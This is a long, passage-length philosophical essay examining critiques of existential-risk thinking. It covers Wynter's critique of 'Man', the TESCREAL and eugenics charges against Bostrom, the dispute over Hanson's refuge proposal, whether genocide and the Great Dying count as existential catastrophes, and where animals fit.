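Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican philosopher and novelist, supplies the kind of historical claim that Højme's argument lacks. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), summarises her 2003 essay on the "overrepresentation of Man". In this account, Christian Europe defined human beings by their relation to God and the supernatural, and its secular successors defined them by reason. The new definition needed an opposite, so they described Black and Indigenous peoples as irrational and less than human. That description helped to justify slavery and colonial conquest and discredited those peoples' knowledge.

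Wynter calls the resulting figure "Man", a Western, middle-class figure who passes for the human being in general. *After the end of the world?* (Chipato and Chandler, 2023) quotes her account of a struggle between seeking the well-being of Man, "which overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself", and seeking the well-being and autonomy of "the human species itself/ourselves".

This makes Wynter an awkward ally for anyone who objects to the species-level focus as such. She wants people to care about the species, and her complaint is that they protect Man while believing they are protecting everybody. A critic who uses her argument against Bostrom has to show that he substitutes Man for the species in this way.

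Bostrom's idea of technological maturity gives this argument some support. If every people on Earth settled permanently into small farming and fishing communities, with good health, little violence and no interest in factories, this would be permanent stagnation on his account, and so an existential catastrophe. Many people would see nothing catastrophic in it. Bostrom can answer that such a world would forgo vast numbers of good lives that technology could make possible. But this view of humanity's potential is contestable, and it is much closer to the aspirations of some societies than to those of others. Ord's definition is less open to the objection, because it refers to humanity's potential without requiring it to be technological.

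*The Subject of Intelligence (2024)*, a conference paper, argues that the word "intelligence" is what lets "humanity" stand for some humans. It argues that talk of AI as an existential risk uses intelligence to explain both why the machine is dangerous and why humanity deserves protection, and that this idea of intelligence carries old rankings by race, gender and species. Bostrom's definition does not itself rank peoples, since all human populations have the capacities it requires. Ranking becomes a danger when a writer treats some humans as more intelligent than others and then ties humanity's prospects to how much intelligence people have.

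### Eugenics and the TESCREAL ideologies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres think this is what happened. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was a strongly optimistic form of transhumanism, singularitarians expect runaway technological change, and cosmists look forward to a future in space. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning. The paper's thesis, as given on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, is that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans in every domain, have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

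The evidence concerns both people and ideas. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, uses its distinction between two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, and governments sterilised people on their advice. The second wave looks to genetic engineering and other new technologies, and its supporters usually say that individuals should choose for themselves.

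Transhumanists use this emphasis on choice to distance themselves from the first wave. Even Højme reads Bostrom's history of the movement as opposed to eugenics, because it stresses individual liberty and the welfare of all humans. Gebru and Torres doubt that transhumanists have broken with the first wave. Silva and Oduro report Gebru and Torres's claim that the newer ideologies still rely on its conceptions of IQ and intelligence.

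Bostrom's 2002 paper supports the critics' argument by including "dysgenic pressures" in its list of possible existential risks. He placed them among the "crunches", disasters in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. The worry, which first-wave eugenicists shared, is that people with less intellectual achievement have more children, so that over many generations the species becomes more fertile and less intelligent. Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres's argument highlights their discussion of the phrase.

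Bostrom thought this scenario unlikely on grounds of rate and timescale, noting that IQ scores had been rising for decades and that evolution works too slowly to matter before other developments overtake it. Even so, the entry is more damaging than any connection through Huxley, because the supposed threat to humanity is that some human beings have too many children, whereas in most of the other scenarios on the list something terrible happens to human beings.

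In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres also cites an old email Bostrom wrote about race and intelligence, for which Bostrom has since apologised. The email gives readers a reason to scrutinise his judgements about people, but it has no bearing on how likely a pandemic is to kill everyone.

### What an idea's origins can show

The standard reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also introduced correlation and regression. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, both committed eugenicists, built much of modern statistics. Researchers now use their methods to measure racial inequalities in health, and nobody thinks the results are false because of who invented the methods. Huxley was also the first head of UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, so if his eugenics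 discredited transhumanism, it ought to discredit nature conservation too.

Concern about extinction also has other origins. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories warned of nuclear war as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". Russell had written with some sympathy about eugenics in the 1920s, so a determined critic could link this warning to eugenics too. But support for eugenics was so common among educated people in Britain at the time that such a link explains very little.

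Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the seven groups share some assumptions but questions whether the label is informative. Brennan objects to treating them as a single movement, and suspects that Torres's real quarrel is with analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments. The objection to treating them as a single movement has some weight, since a person who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets may have no interest in living for ever or settling other galaxies. Globaia's digest similarly allows that many people who work on AI do not know about these ideologies, and says that the paper is about the ideas driving the field.

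If a belief has little support except that it came down from people who wanted it to be true, learning its history should still make us less confident in it. The probability of an asteroid impact isn't open to this doubt, because astronomers can check it. The claim that a less technological future would be a catastrophe is more open to it, because that claim depends largely on judgements about which lives and achievements matter. Critics can also use the history to decide where to look for bias, as Silva and Oduro did when they derived predictions from Wynter's thesis and tested them on research papers.

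A separate charge is about who has the standing to lead. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural (2023)*, a survey of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment, reports that some people in AI ethics think these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want. That could be a reason to deny someone power over other people's futures, but not to disbelieve their warning.

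The same survey reports an explanation that does not depend on ancestry. On this view, elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to be harmed by AI until everyone else has been. This is plausible and fits the gap that Schubert and colleagues found between specialists and the public over whether extinction is uniquely bad. But the specialists in that study had chosen to work on the problem or support that work, so they would probably have differed from the public whatever their wealth. The Chinese answers in Coleman and colleagues' studies also show that people outside the Western elite dread extinction, though perhaps only that elite ranks it above everything else.

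### Mitchell and Chaudhury on white futures

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, extend the argument from the past to the future. They ask whose world writers mean when they warn of the end of the world. They argue that popular and academic books about human extinction, global catastrophic risk and ecological collapse are concerned with "securing white futures" and only appear to be concerned with futures in general. They contrast these books with visions of the future by Black, Indigenous and other writers of colour, which they find more just and more vibrant.

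In passages of their article that the economist Robin Hanson reproduces on his blog, they also say that many of these writers offer plans to rebuild and "improve" existing power structures after a catastrophe. They add that many treat people of colour as instruments or objects of sacrifice.

A critic can point to the text to show that a writer takes industrial society for granted as the goal of recovery, but needs more evidence to show that the writer is motivated by a wish to preserve whiteness. Somebody could make the same assumption out of habit or from a belief that industry keeps children alive.

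*Earth beyond repair* makes a similar case about American films. It argues that three familiar plots, the great flood, the nuclear cataclysm and the population bomb, express a fear of racialised others taking over and of white civilisation declining. It also argues that such stories avoid blaming anyone in particular by imagining a frailty that all humans share. This may well be right about Hollywood, but it is weak evidence about the motives of people who estimate the risk of a pandemic.

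More than one side in this debate uses apocalyptic language. *Apocalypse from Below* places Mitchell and Chaudhury among green thinkers who believe apocalyptic thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory responses to climate change. It also notes that other political theorists have recently tried to reclaim the apocalypse and defend its value.

### Hanson's refuge

The sharpest dispute over Mitchell and Chaudhury's article concerns one paragraph in Hanson's *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), which appeared the following year as a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The paragraph is easier to understand alongside the calculation behind it.

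For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event more severe than some level *s* is roughly proportional to *s*<sup>−α</sup>. The smaller α is, the more of the expected harm comes from rare, enormous events. For deaths in war, Hanson took α to be 0.41. He then assumed that people vary greatly in their ability to withstand disaster. If so, for disasters that kill nearly everyone, the yearly chance that fewer than *n* people survive is proportional to *n*<sup>α</sup>.

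In his example, an event that leaves fewer than 100 survivors has about a one in 500,000 chance of happening each year. He assumed that humanity needs 100 people living near one another to continue, since groups of about 70 seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. If 50 people were enough, the yearly chance of falling below the minimum would drop by about a quarter, because 2<sup>0.41</sup> is roughly 1.33. Slightly improving the prospects of a very small group of survivors is therefore very valuable.

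Hanson proposed refuges, pictured as secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies and a way to block the entrance. He thought most modern equipment would be useless to the people inside, because a hundred people cannot run an industrial economy. Perhaps they could not even sustain farming, so they might have to begin by hunting and gathering. He wrote that it might therefore make sense to "stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", along with their tools. They would have to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" until it was time to come out. Perhaps they could rotate between the refuge and a protected region where they lived simply and kept up their skills. He also suggested testing refuges by isolating real people near them for long periods.

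In the passages Hanson reproduces, Mitchell and Chaudhury call him an "American settler economist" and describe the proposal as a stunning display of "white possessive logic". They say he "quite literally" suggests imprisoning and enslaving living people of colour so that whiteness can regenerate. Hanson chose these passages, so the article may contain context he left out.

Hanson replied that he had meant to hire people. He wrote that if someone planning a long hike through a remote area proposes taking an experienced hunter-gatherer as a guide, nobody assumes that they intend to enslave the guide. He said he would have paid the foragers and farmers whatever it took to gain their consent, and that he didn't much care about their race or that of the people who would later fill the world. He also asked how repopulating the Earth with people of colour could possibly promote whiteness. A reader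 commenting on the post suggested that the critics had misunderstood "disciplined" to mean that somebody else would do the disciplining.

Hanson is right to reject the charge of enslavement. The chapter does not mention pay or consent, but it does not mention force either, so "quite literally" is false. Mitchell and Chaudhury also get his timescale wrong. They say he calculates that 100 survivors would return to the hunter-gatherer stage within 20,000 years and progress from there. In the chapter, the survivors take up hunting and gathering near the start, and 20,000 years is how long humanity takes to regain its present population and productivity.

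The claim that Hanson wants to restore existing power structures does not fit his argument well either. He says that on a cosmic scale it matters little whether returning to our level of development takes a thousand years or a hundred thousand. His priority is that somebody survives. In his scenario, the bankers and economists die, and the foragers could become the ancestors of everyone after them.

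Some of the criticism is justified. Hanson writes about stocking a refuge with people as one might write about stocking it with seeds, considering only their usefulness. He doesn't ask what a community of hunter-gatherers would want, or why its members should spend part of their lives in a mine for the sake of a future civilisation. Paying volunteers would answer the charge of slavery, but many foraging peoples depend on governments that control their land, and an offer from a rich institution might be hard to refuse. The chapter also treats foraging as the lowest stage in a progression to farming and then industry. That is a defensible account of how the world's population and output grew, but it doesn't show that foragers ought to want to farm or industrialise.

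Beckstead (2015) suggests a simpler way to get much of what Hanson wanted, since isolated peoples who prefer to be left alone already serve as refuges to some extent. If that is right, protecting their territory and keeping outsiders away would help the species as well as the peoples themselves, without moving anyone into a mine. But this would be a worrying foundation for their rights, because a government that protected them only as insurance could stop when it found a cheaper alternative.

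### Doubts about the alternative futures

Mitchell and Chaudhury offer Black, Indigenous and other futurisms as alternatives to white futures. Chipato and Chandler share much of their hostility to the standard picture of progress but doubt this remedy. They discuss a group of writers they call affirmative, who hold that the apocalypse has already happened for enslaved and colonised peoples and who look for better futures in the ways of life those peoples created afterwards. Wynter partly fits this group, since she wants to recover different "genres of being human" rather than abandon the idea of the human.

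Chipato and Chandler object that the qualities these writers admire are often improvisation, adaptation and resilience, which people developed because they had to live with violence. They argue that building a future on endless adaptation means accepting the world that made it necessary, so the promised alternative would keep the foundations of the present world. They also warn against dividing the world into modern peoples and others who carry a saving wisdom, because this flatters the others while giving them more work to do for everyone else.

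They take a related complaint from the political scientist Delf Rothe, who says that thinkers who turn to Indigenous knowledge for help with environmental collapse value it only so far as white people can use it to guarantee their own survival. This resembles the charge against Hanson, because a critic of modernity can treat hunter-gatherers as a means to humanity's moral repair, just as an economist can treat them as a means to its recovery. Many of the thinkers Rothe criticises would nonetheless be appalled by Hanson's chapter.

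Chipato and Chandler, who call their own position the "Black Horizon", decline to offer any future. They regard the modern world as fundamentally anti-Black and want to take it apart before anyone plans a better one. By "the world" they mean a social order, so they are not calling for human extinction. But their position offers little help to someone deciding whether to fund pandemic vaccines or how to share places in a shelter, because those choices arise while the existing order remains. It also depends on human survival more than its language suggests, since people have to be alive to dismantle that order.

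## Genocide, colonisation and the survival of peoples

The arguments about "Man" and white futures mostly concern what writers on existential risk take for granted, but Bostrom wrote about genocide openly. His grid gives it as the example of a terminal catastrophe on a local scale, one step short of existential risk in scope. In *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods make that placement central to their case against him.

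### Ripples and dung beetles

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed dangers that people have long experience of, including both world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. He called such events tragic for the people immediately affected, but wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Schuster and Woods begin with this sentence, which they find callous, and see in Bostrom's work a colonialist attitude that plays down genocide and Indigenous suffering.

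Bostrom explained the metaphor by saying that these disasters had made little difference to how much people suffer or enjoy life overall, and had not settled what becomes of the species in the long run. The claim about the species' fate is defensible, but the claim about suffering is much harder to accept, since the Second World War alone killed some 70 million people. The suffering it caused looks small only when compared with all the suffering and happiness there has ever been or might ever be.

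In 2013 Bostrom published a graph of world population since 1900 and remarked in the caption that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". Schuster and Woods object that he uses the graph to confirm his own definition, and they are right that the result follows from what he chose to plot. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the world's population at the time. An equally accurate graph of the world's Jewish population would show a fall from about 16.6 million in 1939 to about 11 million in 1945, and it would still not have returned to its 1939 level.

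Schuster and Woods also answer Bostrom's complaint that researchers neglect human extinction. He had found 900 papers on dung beetles in Scopus, a database of academic research, and fewer than 50 on human extinction. They repeated the search in March 2020, added genocide as a topic, and also used JSTOR, which covers mostly the humanities and social sciences.

| Search term | Scopus | JSTOR |
|---|---|---|
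| Human extinction | 100 | 66,809 |
| Dung beetles | 2,103 | – |
| Genocide | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | 138,280 | 134,089 |

The Scopus figures rather support Bostrom, since dung beetles are still ahead of human extinction by 21 to 1. The JSTOR figure for human extinction is half the figure for "extinction" alone, which suggests that the search picked up any article containing both words, such as one on how human hunters killed off the mammoth. (Schuster and Woods themselves note that "extinction" has an unrelated meaning in psychology.)

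Schuster and Woods have a better point about genocide. Thousands of scholars have studied how societies come to kill on a vast scale and how others might stop them, but Schuster and Woods find a "stunning lack of attention" to this work in the study of existential risk. Since existential risk researchers worry about deliberate mass killing, they ought to read it. Much of the field has moved away from Bostrom's strict standard, but Schuster and Woods say it still dominates popular coverage, in The Good Robot's interview *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*.

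### Living after the disaster

Some peoples have already lived through the kind of catastrophe that others fear. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some of the Potawatomi to move from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains. Whyte (2019), in *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe*, writes that his ancestors moved some 1,000 miles and had to adjust rapidly to a completely different ecosystem and climate. The botanist Robin Kimmerer, also Potawatomi, sees today's warming as the second time her people have had to adapt to a change of climate that others imposed on them.

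Whyte generalises from such cases in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*. He argues that under colonialism Indigenous peoples have endured ecosystem collapse, species loss, economic crash, drastic relocation and cultural disintegration, all of which many non-Indigenous people dread. Schuster and Woods quote this list as his own idea, but he credits it to the work of Candis Callison, who writes about Arctic peoples.

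Whyte's argument also concerns collective agency. The Anishinaabe, the group of peoples that includes the Potawatomi, used to change their political institutions with the seasons, so that clans, bands or villages held authority at different times of the year. American settlers claimed title to the land, set out to end this system and dismissed the leadership of women. Whyte thinks the ancestors who met those settlers would see the present as a dystopia, in which their people live with "dramatically curtailed collective agency".

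A people's loss of the power to shape its own future is very close to what Bostrom describes as an outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. If such a loss is a catastrophe for humanity, it is hard to see why it would be anything less for the Potawatomi. The difference is that Whyte would not call his own people's loss permanent, since much of his essay is about what Indigenous peoples are rebuilding.

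Whyte does not object to caring about distant generations. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant, and he describes a habit of asking how people of the past and the future would judge what we do now. One question he reports is how to become a good ancestor, which many longtermists also ask. But he rejects the story in which a stable present gives way to a dreadful future. He thinks it leaves out colonialism's part in causing climate change, and he adds that some would-be allies cast themselves as saviours of Indigenous peoples.

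Whyte is writing about climate change, which few people expect to kill everyone, and his evidence comes from peoples who survived. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes the Anishinaabe activist Winona LaDuke's figure of more than 2,000 Indigenous nations extinct in the western hemisphere. No member of those nations is left to describe life after the apocalypse. Their extinction is the clearest proof that a disaster can end a people while the rest of humanity carries on.

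### Many worlds, many endings

The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro take a related view in their book *The Ends of the World*. Peterson (2018), in *Humans and Terrans at the Ends of the World*, explains that in their view a world is always somebody's world, so there are as many worlds as human accounts of one. The South American peoples they discuss have different ideas about the end of the world, but share the belief that it has already happened once.

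The excerpt from Danowski and Viveiros de Castro's *Is There Any World to Come?* (2015) describes such a world. In many Amazonian myths, people existed before anything else, and some of them later turned into animals, plants, rivers and stars. A jaguar or a wild pig therefore belongs to a society of its own, and what Europeans call the environment is a "society of societies". Colonists who kill or drive away the people who live by such an account also break up relationships that perhaps no other people know how to maintain.

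Danowski and Viveiros de Castro call the end of the world a "fractal" event, one that happens at different scales. They head their discussion with a line from Davi Kopenawa, a Yanomami shaman and political leader, who says he does not want to die again.

Woodard (2022), in *Colonial Ends/Ends of Life*, understands why people who have suffered genocide might distrust the category of extinction, but thinks it is a mistake to deny that extinction is universal. Woodard rejects the idea that it is just one more ending or a Western preoccupation, drawing on Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas about extinction, who distinguishes apocalypse, as the sense of an end, from extinction, as the end of sense. People can live through the end of their own world or watch another people's world end, but nobody can experience being extinct.

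"The world has already ended" may be true of a people's way of life but not of humanity, and the loss of a way of life does not make human extinction any less likely. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro are less hostile to thinking about humanity as a species than their talk of many worlds might suggest. Peterson reports that they agree with the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty that capitalism alone cannot explain the planetary crisis, since Soviet-style communism could have done similar damage. They also agree with him that people will need a new consciousness of themselves as a species to stop the crisis.

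### The Americas after 1492

The largest known loss of peoples began when Europeans arrived in the Americas. Nobody took a census beforehand, so historians estimate the earlier population from tribute records, the reported size of armies, the remains of houses and later colonial counts. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combines 119 published estimates for seven regions in every possible way.

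| | Central estimate | Middle half of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Population in 1492 | 60.5 million | 44.8 to 78.2 million |
| Share lost over the next century | 90% | 87% to 92% |
| Population in 1600 | 6.1 million | 4.5 to 7.8 million |

The population therefore fell by about 54 million. Pruitt (2019), reporting the study for History.com, gives around 56 million deaths. The uncertainty is larger than the table suggests, because the range shown covers only the middle half of the results, and Koch and colleagues included every estimate without judging its quality. Earlier estimates of the 1492 population vary widely. Some scholars of the early and mid-twentieth century gave very low figures because they used colonial censuses to estimate the population before the epidemics. Later writers often quote about 40 million, and one well-known estimate is 112 million. If 40 million is right, a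 90% loss would still be a fall of 36 million.

The central estimate of deaths equals more than a tenth of everyone alive in 1500, a larger share than the 1918 influenza killed. The return of farmland to forest, together with changes in land use elsewhere, may explain 47% to 67% of a fall in atmospheric carbon dioxide at the time, which is recorded in Antarctic ice. Bostrom's grid still classes the destruction of these peoples as local, a word that fits poorly if the effects reached the whole atmosphere.

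Most of these deaths were not genocide in the legal sense, because the 1948 United Nations convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Koch and colleagues attribute most of the deaths to epidemics, with war, slavery and hunger adding to the toll. Some colonists set out to exterminate the people in their way, and many more enslaved or displaced the survivors of epidemics when they most needed food and rest. Intent matters greatly in assigning blame but doesn't affect whether a people still exists, because smallpox can end a people as completely as an army can.

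### Is genocide an existential risk?

Schuster and Woods make three claims that need different evidence: that genocide is existential for the people it targets, that it endangers the human species, and that Bostrom's way of classifying risks makes genocide seem less important than it is.

Hardly anyone would deny that genocide is existential for its victims. Bostrom agrees, calling it terminal, but he reserves the word "existential" for humanity as a whole. One could call genocide an existential risk to a people without changing any belief about the facts. Genocides often fail to destroy a whole people, though. Armenians, Jews and Tutsis all survive as peoples, and the Genocide Convention's phrase "in whole or in part" covers the attempts to destroy them, which killed so many.

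For the claim that genocide endangers the species, Schuster and Woods turn to the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany. Arendt wrote that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself" and called the concentration camps the laboratories where they tested it. Schuster and Woods build on this as follows:

1. People who commit genocide want to remove one way of being human for good and to make new rules for everyone who is left.
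2. They thereby seek a permanent remaking of the human condition.
3. A permanent constraint on humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's own definition.
4. Genocide therefore threatens the species, even when most of the species survives.

They add that genocide proves there is nothing in the human condition to stop people from utterly destroying one another.

This is a weak argument about extinction. People who commit genocide nearly always want their own group to survive and prosper, and the world's population more than tripled in the century of the Holocaust and the genocides in Cambodia and Rwanda. The danger to everyone else would be much greater if the killers used a weapon they could not aim. A pathogen designed to attack one population, for example, might well spread to all the others.

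The argument from lost potential is stronger, but it depends less on what the killers want than on whether they succeed. Bostrom and Ord would both call it an existential catastrophe if a genocidal regime conquered the whole world and could never fall, and Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes a repressive totalitarian world government. The Nazis wanted to remake humanity permanently, but they were defeated after twelve years, so their rule would not count as an existential catastrophe on this view.

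Potential could also disappear gradually. Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, argued that the world has only as much culture as its nations create, so destroying a nation deprives everyone of its future contributions. That loss is permanent, but whether it is drastic depends on how many nations are destroyed. The loss of one people among thousands probably is not drastic, but the loss of nearly all of the world's 7,000 or so languages, along with the ways of life that go with them, could fairly be called so. Ord's definition could count this as an existential catastrophe. It would be harder to count under Bostrom's, because a single worldwide culture might still reach technological maturity.

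Schuster and Woods go further and trace the logic of genocide to attempts to "solve" existential risk once and for all. The historical claim is too strong, because the major genocides of the last century were not attempts to save humanity from extinction. But their perpetrators often claimed to be saving their own people, so talk of survival can help to excuse mass murder. Arendt's own remedy was to build durable public institutions and shared long-term goods, and many people who work on existential risk would gladly fund that.

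### Does the classification lower genocide's priority?

Defenders can reply that classifying a disaster by its scope does not rank the worth of its victims, just as calling an earthquake regional does not belittle the people it killed. They can add that there is a real difference between a disaster from which humanity recovers and one from which it doesn't, and that this difference needs a name. In *The Precipice*, Ord discusses past catastrophes in these terms. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, yet European civilisation survived, which is some evidence of how much loss a society can bear.

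This is a good defence of asking whether the whole recovers, but the same question gives a strange answer for the Americas. About a billion people live there today, some 17 times Koch and colleagues' estimate for 1492, so by total population the hemisphere has more than recovered. But newcomers multiplied on land that other peoples had lost, and those peoples would call this replacement. The Taíno of the Caribbean, whom Columbus met on his first voyage, have descendants among today's population, but their language has no native speakers left.

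The defence also covers only the grid's use as a set of labels, and Bostrom later used it to rank risks as well. To someone who followed only his maxipok rule, preventing a genocide would matter only as far as it changed the chance of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom does not ask for this, since he says that there are clearly other moral ends. But he says little about what they are or how much they matter, so readers have to work that out themselves.

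### Two disasters with the same death toll

Suppose one disaster, perhaps a contaminated medicine, kills 100,000 people scattered across the world. A second also kills 100,000, but they are all the members of one people, who live on one island and share a language that nobody else speaks.

| | Scattered victims | An entire people |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of humanity lost | 0.0012% | 0.0012% |
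| Can humanity recover? | Yes | Yes |
| Peoples ended | None | One |

Suppose one disaster kills people scattered across many societies, and another kills the same number by wiping out an entire people. Humanity survives both. After the first, every victim's language, religion and home town carries on, and most victims have family to bury them. After the second, nobody is left to mourn the dead in their own way, inherit their land, finish their work or press their claims against whoever was responsible.

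Someone who values the survival of peoples can count it alongside the number of deaths. Suppose they think the end of a people is as bad as 20,000 further deaths. If they could prevent only one disaster, they would save the islanders even if the medicine threatened up to 120,000 people. If it threatened 130,000, they would let the islanders die. The numbers are invented, but anyone who gives the survival of a people some finite weight has to set a threshold somewhere. In some cases this means more individuals would die, and their families could reasonably ask why. The only honest answer is that every life counted equally, but the survival of a people counted too.

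Parfit's comparison of the two wars works on this smaller scale. If 99,000 of the islanders die, the last thousand may rebuild, but if those thousand die as well, the people is gone. If the end of a people counts as much as 20,000 deaths, losing the last thousand is as bad as 21,000 deaths, compared with 99,000 in the step before. The last step would be the greater loss only for somebody who valued the survival of the people at more than 98,000 lives, nearly its whole population.

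Parfit could reach his conclusion about humanity more easily because extinction removes all future lives. When only one people ends, others may move onto its land and have children there, so the number of future lives may hardly change. Adding up future lives will therefore never account for what a people loses when others take its place.

In the hardest version of the example, none of the islanders die, but a government resettles them in a dozen cities and sends their children to schools that forbid their language. Within two generations, they no longer exist as a people. This loss would not appear in a count of deaths, although several governments did roughly this to Indigenous peoples. If the young islanders had instead left for better jobs and stopped speaking the language at home, the people would still have disappeared, but it is much less clear that anyone would have done wrong.

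Charles Taylor, writing about Quebec, defended policies meant to ensure that future generations would include French speakers. Jürgen Habermas replied that we cannot protect cultures the way we conserve endangered species, because a culture lives only if its members remain free to criticise or leave it. Will Kymlicka's view is easier to reconcile with concern for individuals. He argues that a culture matters because it gives its members options for how to live. On this view, forced assimilation is a serious wrong, but voluntary change usually isn't. The view does not fully explain why the deaths of all the islanders would be worse than 100,000 scattered deaths, since no members would remain to use the options. Explaining that requires Lemkin's idea that the rest of the world also loses something, or the idea that a people has value of its own.

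Valuing the survival of a people can lead to practical decisions. In December 2020 the Cherokee Nation made fluent Cherokee speakers, who numbered only about 2,000, among the first people offered Covid-19 vaccines. Many were elderly and would have had a claim to priority anyway, but the nation also recognised that a speaker's death was a loss to the Cherokee people that the death toll did not measure.

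### Apocalypse as a politics of the oppressed

Mitchell and Chaudhury treat warnings about the end of the world as coming largely from powerful white people. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, points to a long history of such visions among oppressed people. Visions of the end inspired slave revolts such as Nat Turner's in Virginia in 1831. The Trinidadian historian C. L. R. James read the Book of Revelation as the work of a man whose country Rome had conquered and who imagined Rome in ruins.

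Davidson accepts that apocalyptic politics is dangerous, because people who are certain that the end is coming may hasten it or use it to silence everyone who disagrees. He therefore proposes to judge apocalyptic movements as just war theory judges wars, by their causes, conduct and consequences. He is mainly interested in the causes. He argues that when oppression is part of the normal working of a society, ordinary reforms leave it in place, so imagining the end of that society shows the oppressed where they stand and opens possibilities that seemed closed. He cites W. E. B. Du Bois's 1920 story "The Comet", in which a disaster in New York lets a Black man eat in a hotel that would have turned him away the day before.

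Davidson thinks that when powerful people talk of the end of the world, they hide the choices they still have. His examples include billionaires who present bunkers and space colonies as the only way to survive. He also considers movements that merely claim to speak for the oppressed, such as the Nazis, who took over the apocalyptic language of medieval peasant revolts. Following the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, he argues that we should look at who was really in charge. In the Nazi case, that included big business.

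Davidson's tests are useful for judging political movements but much less useful for judging a warning. An astronomer with a comfortable salary may be right about an asteroid. None of the tests assesses how likely the catastrophe is, though the test of conduct does call for humility about predictions. "Apocalypse" can also mean either the end of a social order or the death of everyone. Turner and James hoped for the end of a social order, which needed survivors to enjoy what came next. Du Bois's hero, likewise, can gain from the comet only if he survives it.

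When the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki founded their national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, in 1956, they resolved to save humanity through what they had learned from their suffering, and to save themselves at the same time. They treated the destruction of their cities as a reason to prevent the destruction of everyone.

Aimé Césaire, a Martinican poet and politician whom Davidson also cites, sought a similar connection. He helped found Negritude, a movement of French-speaking Black writers who affirmed African and Caribbean culture against the demand to assimilate. In a public letter of 1956, he wrote that people could lose themselves by retreating into the particular or by dissolving into the universal, and that he wanted a universal rich in everything particular.

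A paper presented at an international relations conference in June 2026 applied his work to catastrophic risk. It criticised the growing concern with future generations in climate policy, arguing that liberal appeals to humanity as a whole overlook how differently people have experienced catastrophe, and so fail to build real solidarity. It also claimed that half of this century's future generations will come from Africa. If that is roughly right, people who work to protect future generations are already working largely for Africans, whether or not they have Africans in mind. But it also makes it harder to justify planning for those generations in institutions where Africans have little say.

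## Animals, ecosystems and machine successors

In the Amazonian myths that Danowski and Viveiros de Castro retell, jaguars and wild pigs belong to societies of their own. Animals have a much smaller place in writing on existential risk, perhaps smaller than that of machines. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity's successors need not be *Homo sapiens*, but they must be intelligent. If humans died out and elephants lived contentedly for another ten million years, Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe, but he might not if humans left behind conscious machines that lived well.

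A defender can answer that the definition specifies whose future is at stake but leaves open whose suffering matters. Bostrom's definition refers to "desirable" development, and a reader may well think that a future full of miserable animals is undesirable. O'Brien (2024), a philosopher who wants longtermists to take animals seriously, notes that Bostrom once suggested in a footnote that humans might have a responsibility to help animals suffering in the wild. According to *Animals and Longtermism*, people who care about the distant future of all beings that can feel are as much longtermists as anyone else.

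*Beyond Humans*, an essay on the meaning of "existential catastrophe", reviews the three usual types: human extinction, a collapse without recovery and a dystopia without escape. None of them mentions sentient beings.

Schuster and Woods prefer to start from living bodies rather than intelligence. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, another chapter of *Calamity Theory*, they complain that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" means. For existentialist philosophers, to exist is to live as a fragile body among others, with no guarantee of lasting. Schuster and Woods think this idea need not be limited to humans. In their reading, Bostrom treats mortality as a problem for posthumans to solve, so that they can have everything existence offers without its burdens.

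If fragility is what matters, more intelligent beings have no special claim to survival, because a pig can suffer and die just as a person can. But fragility doesn't help much in choosing between them. A mouse and a child in a burning house are both fragile, and almost anyone would save the child without hesitating.

### More than a great many deaths

The field of international relations is largely about survival and security, usually of states. In *Is IR going extinct?*, Mitchell (2017) argues that the field has no framework for mass extinction, although evidence from conservation biology suggests that the Earth may be entering its sixth. The field's thinkers have treated extinction as "a superlative of death", which Mitchell calls a profound category mistake.

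The passenger pigeon shows how the extinction of a species differs from the deaths of individual animals. Hunters killed these birds in enormous numbers in the nineteenth century, and the last known one died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. A count of deaths that day would include one pigeon, but not the loss of a way of being alive or of every pigeon that might have hatched later.

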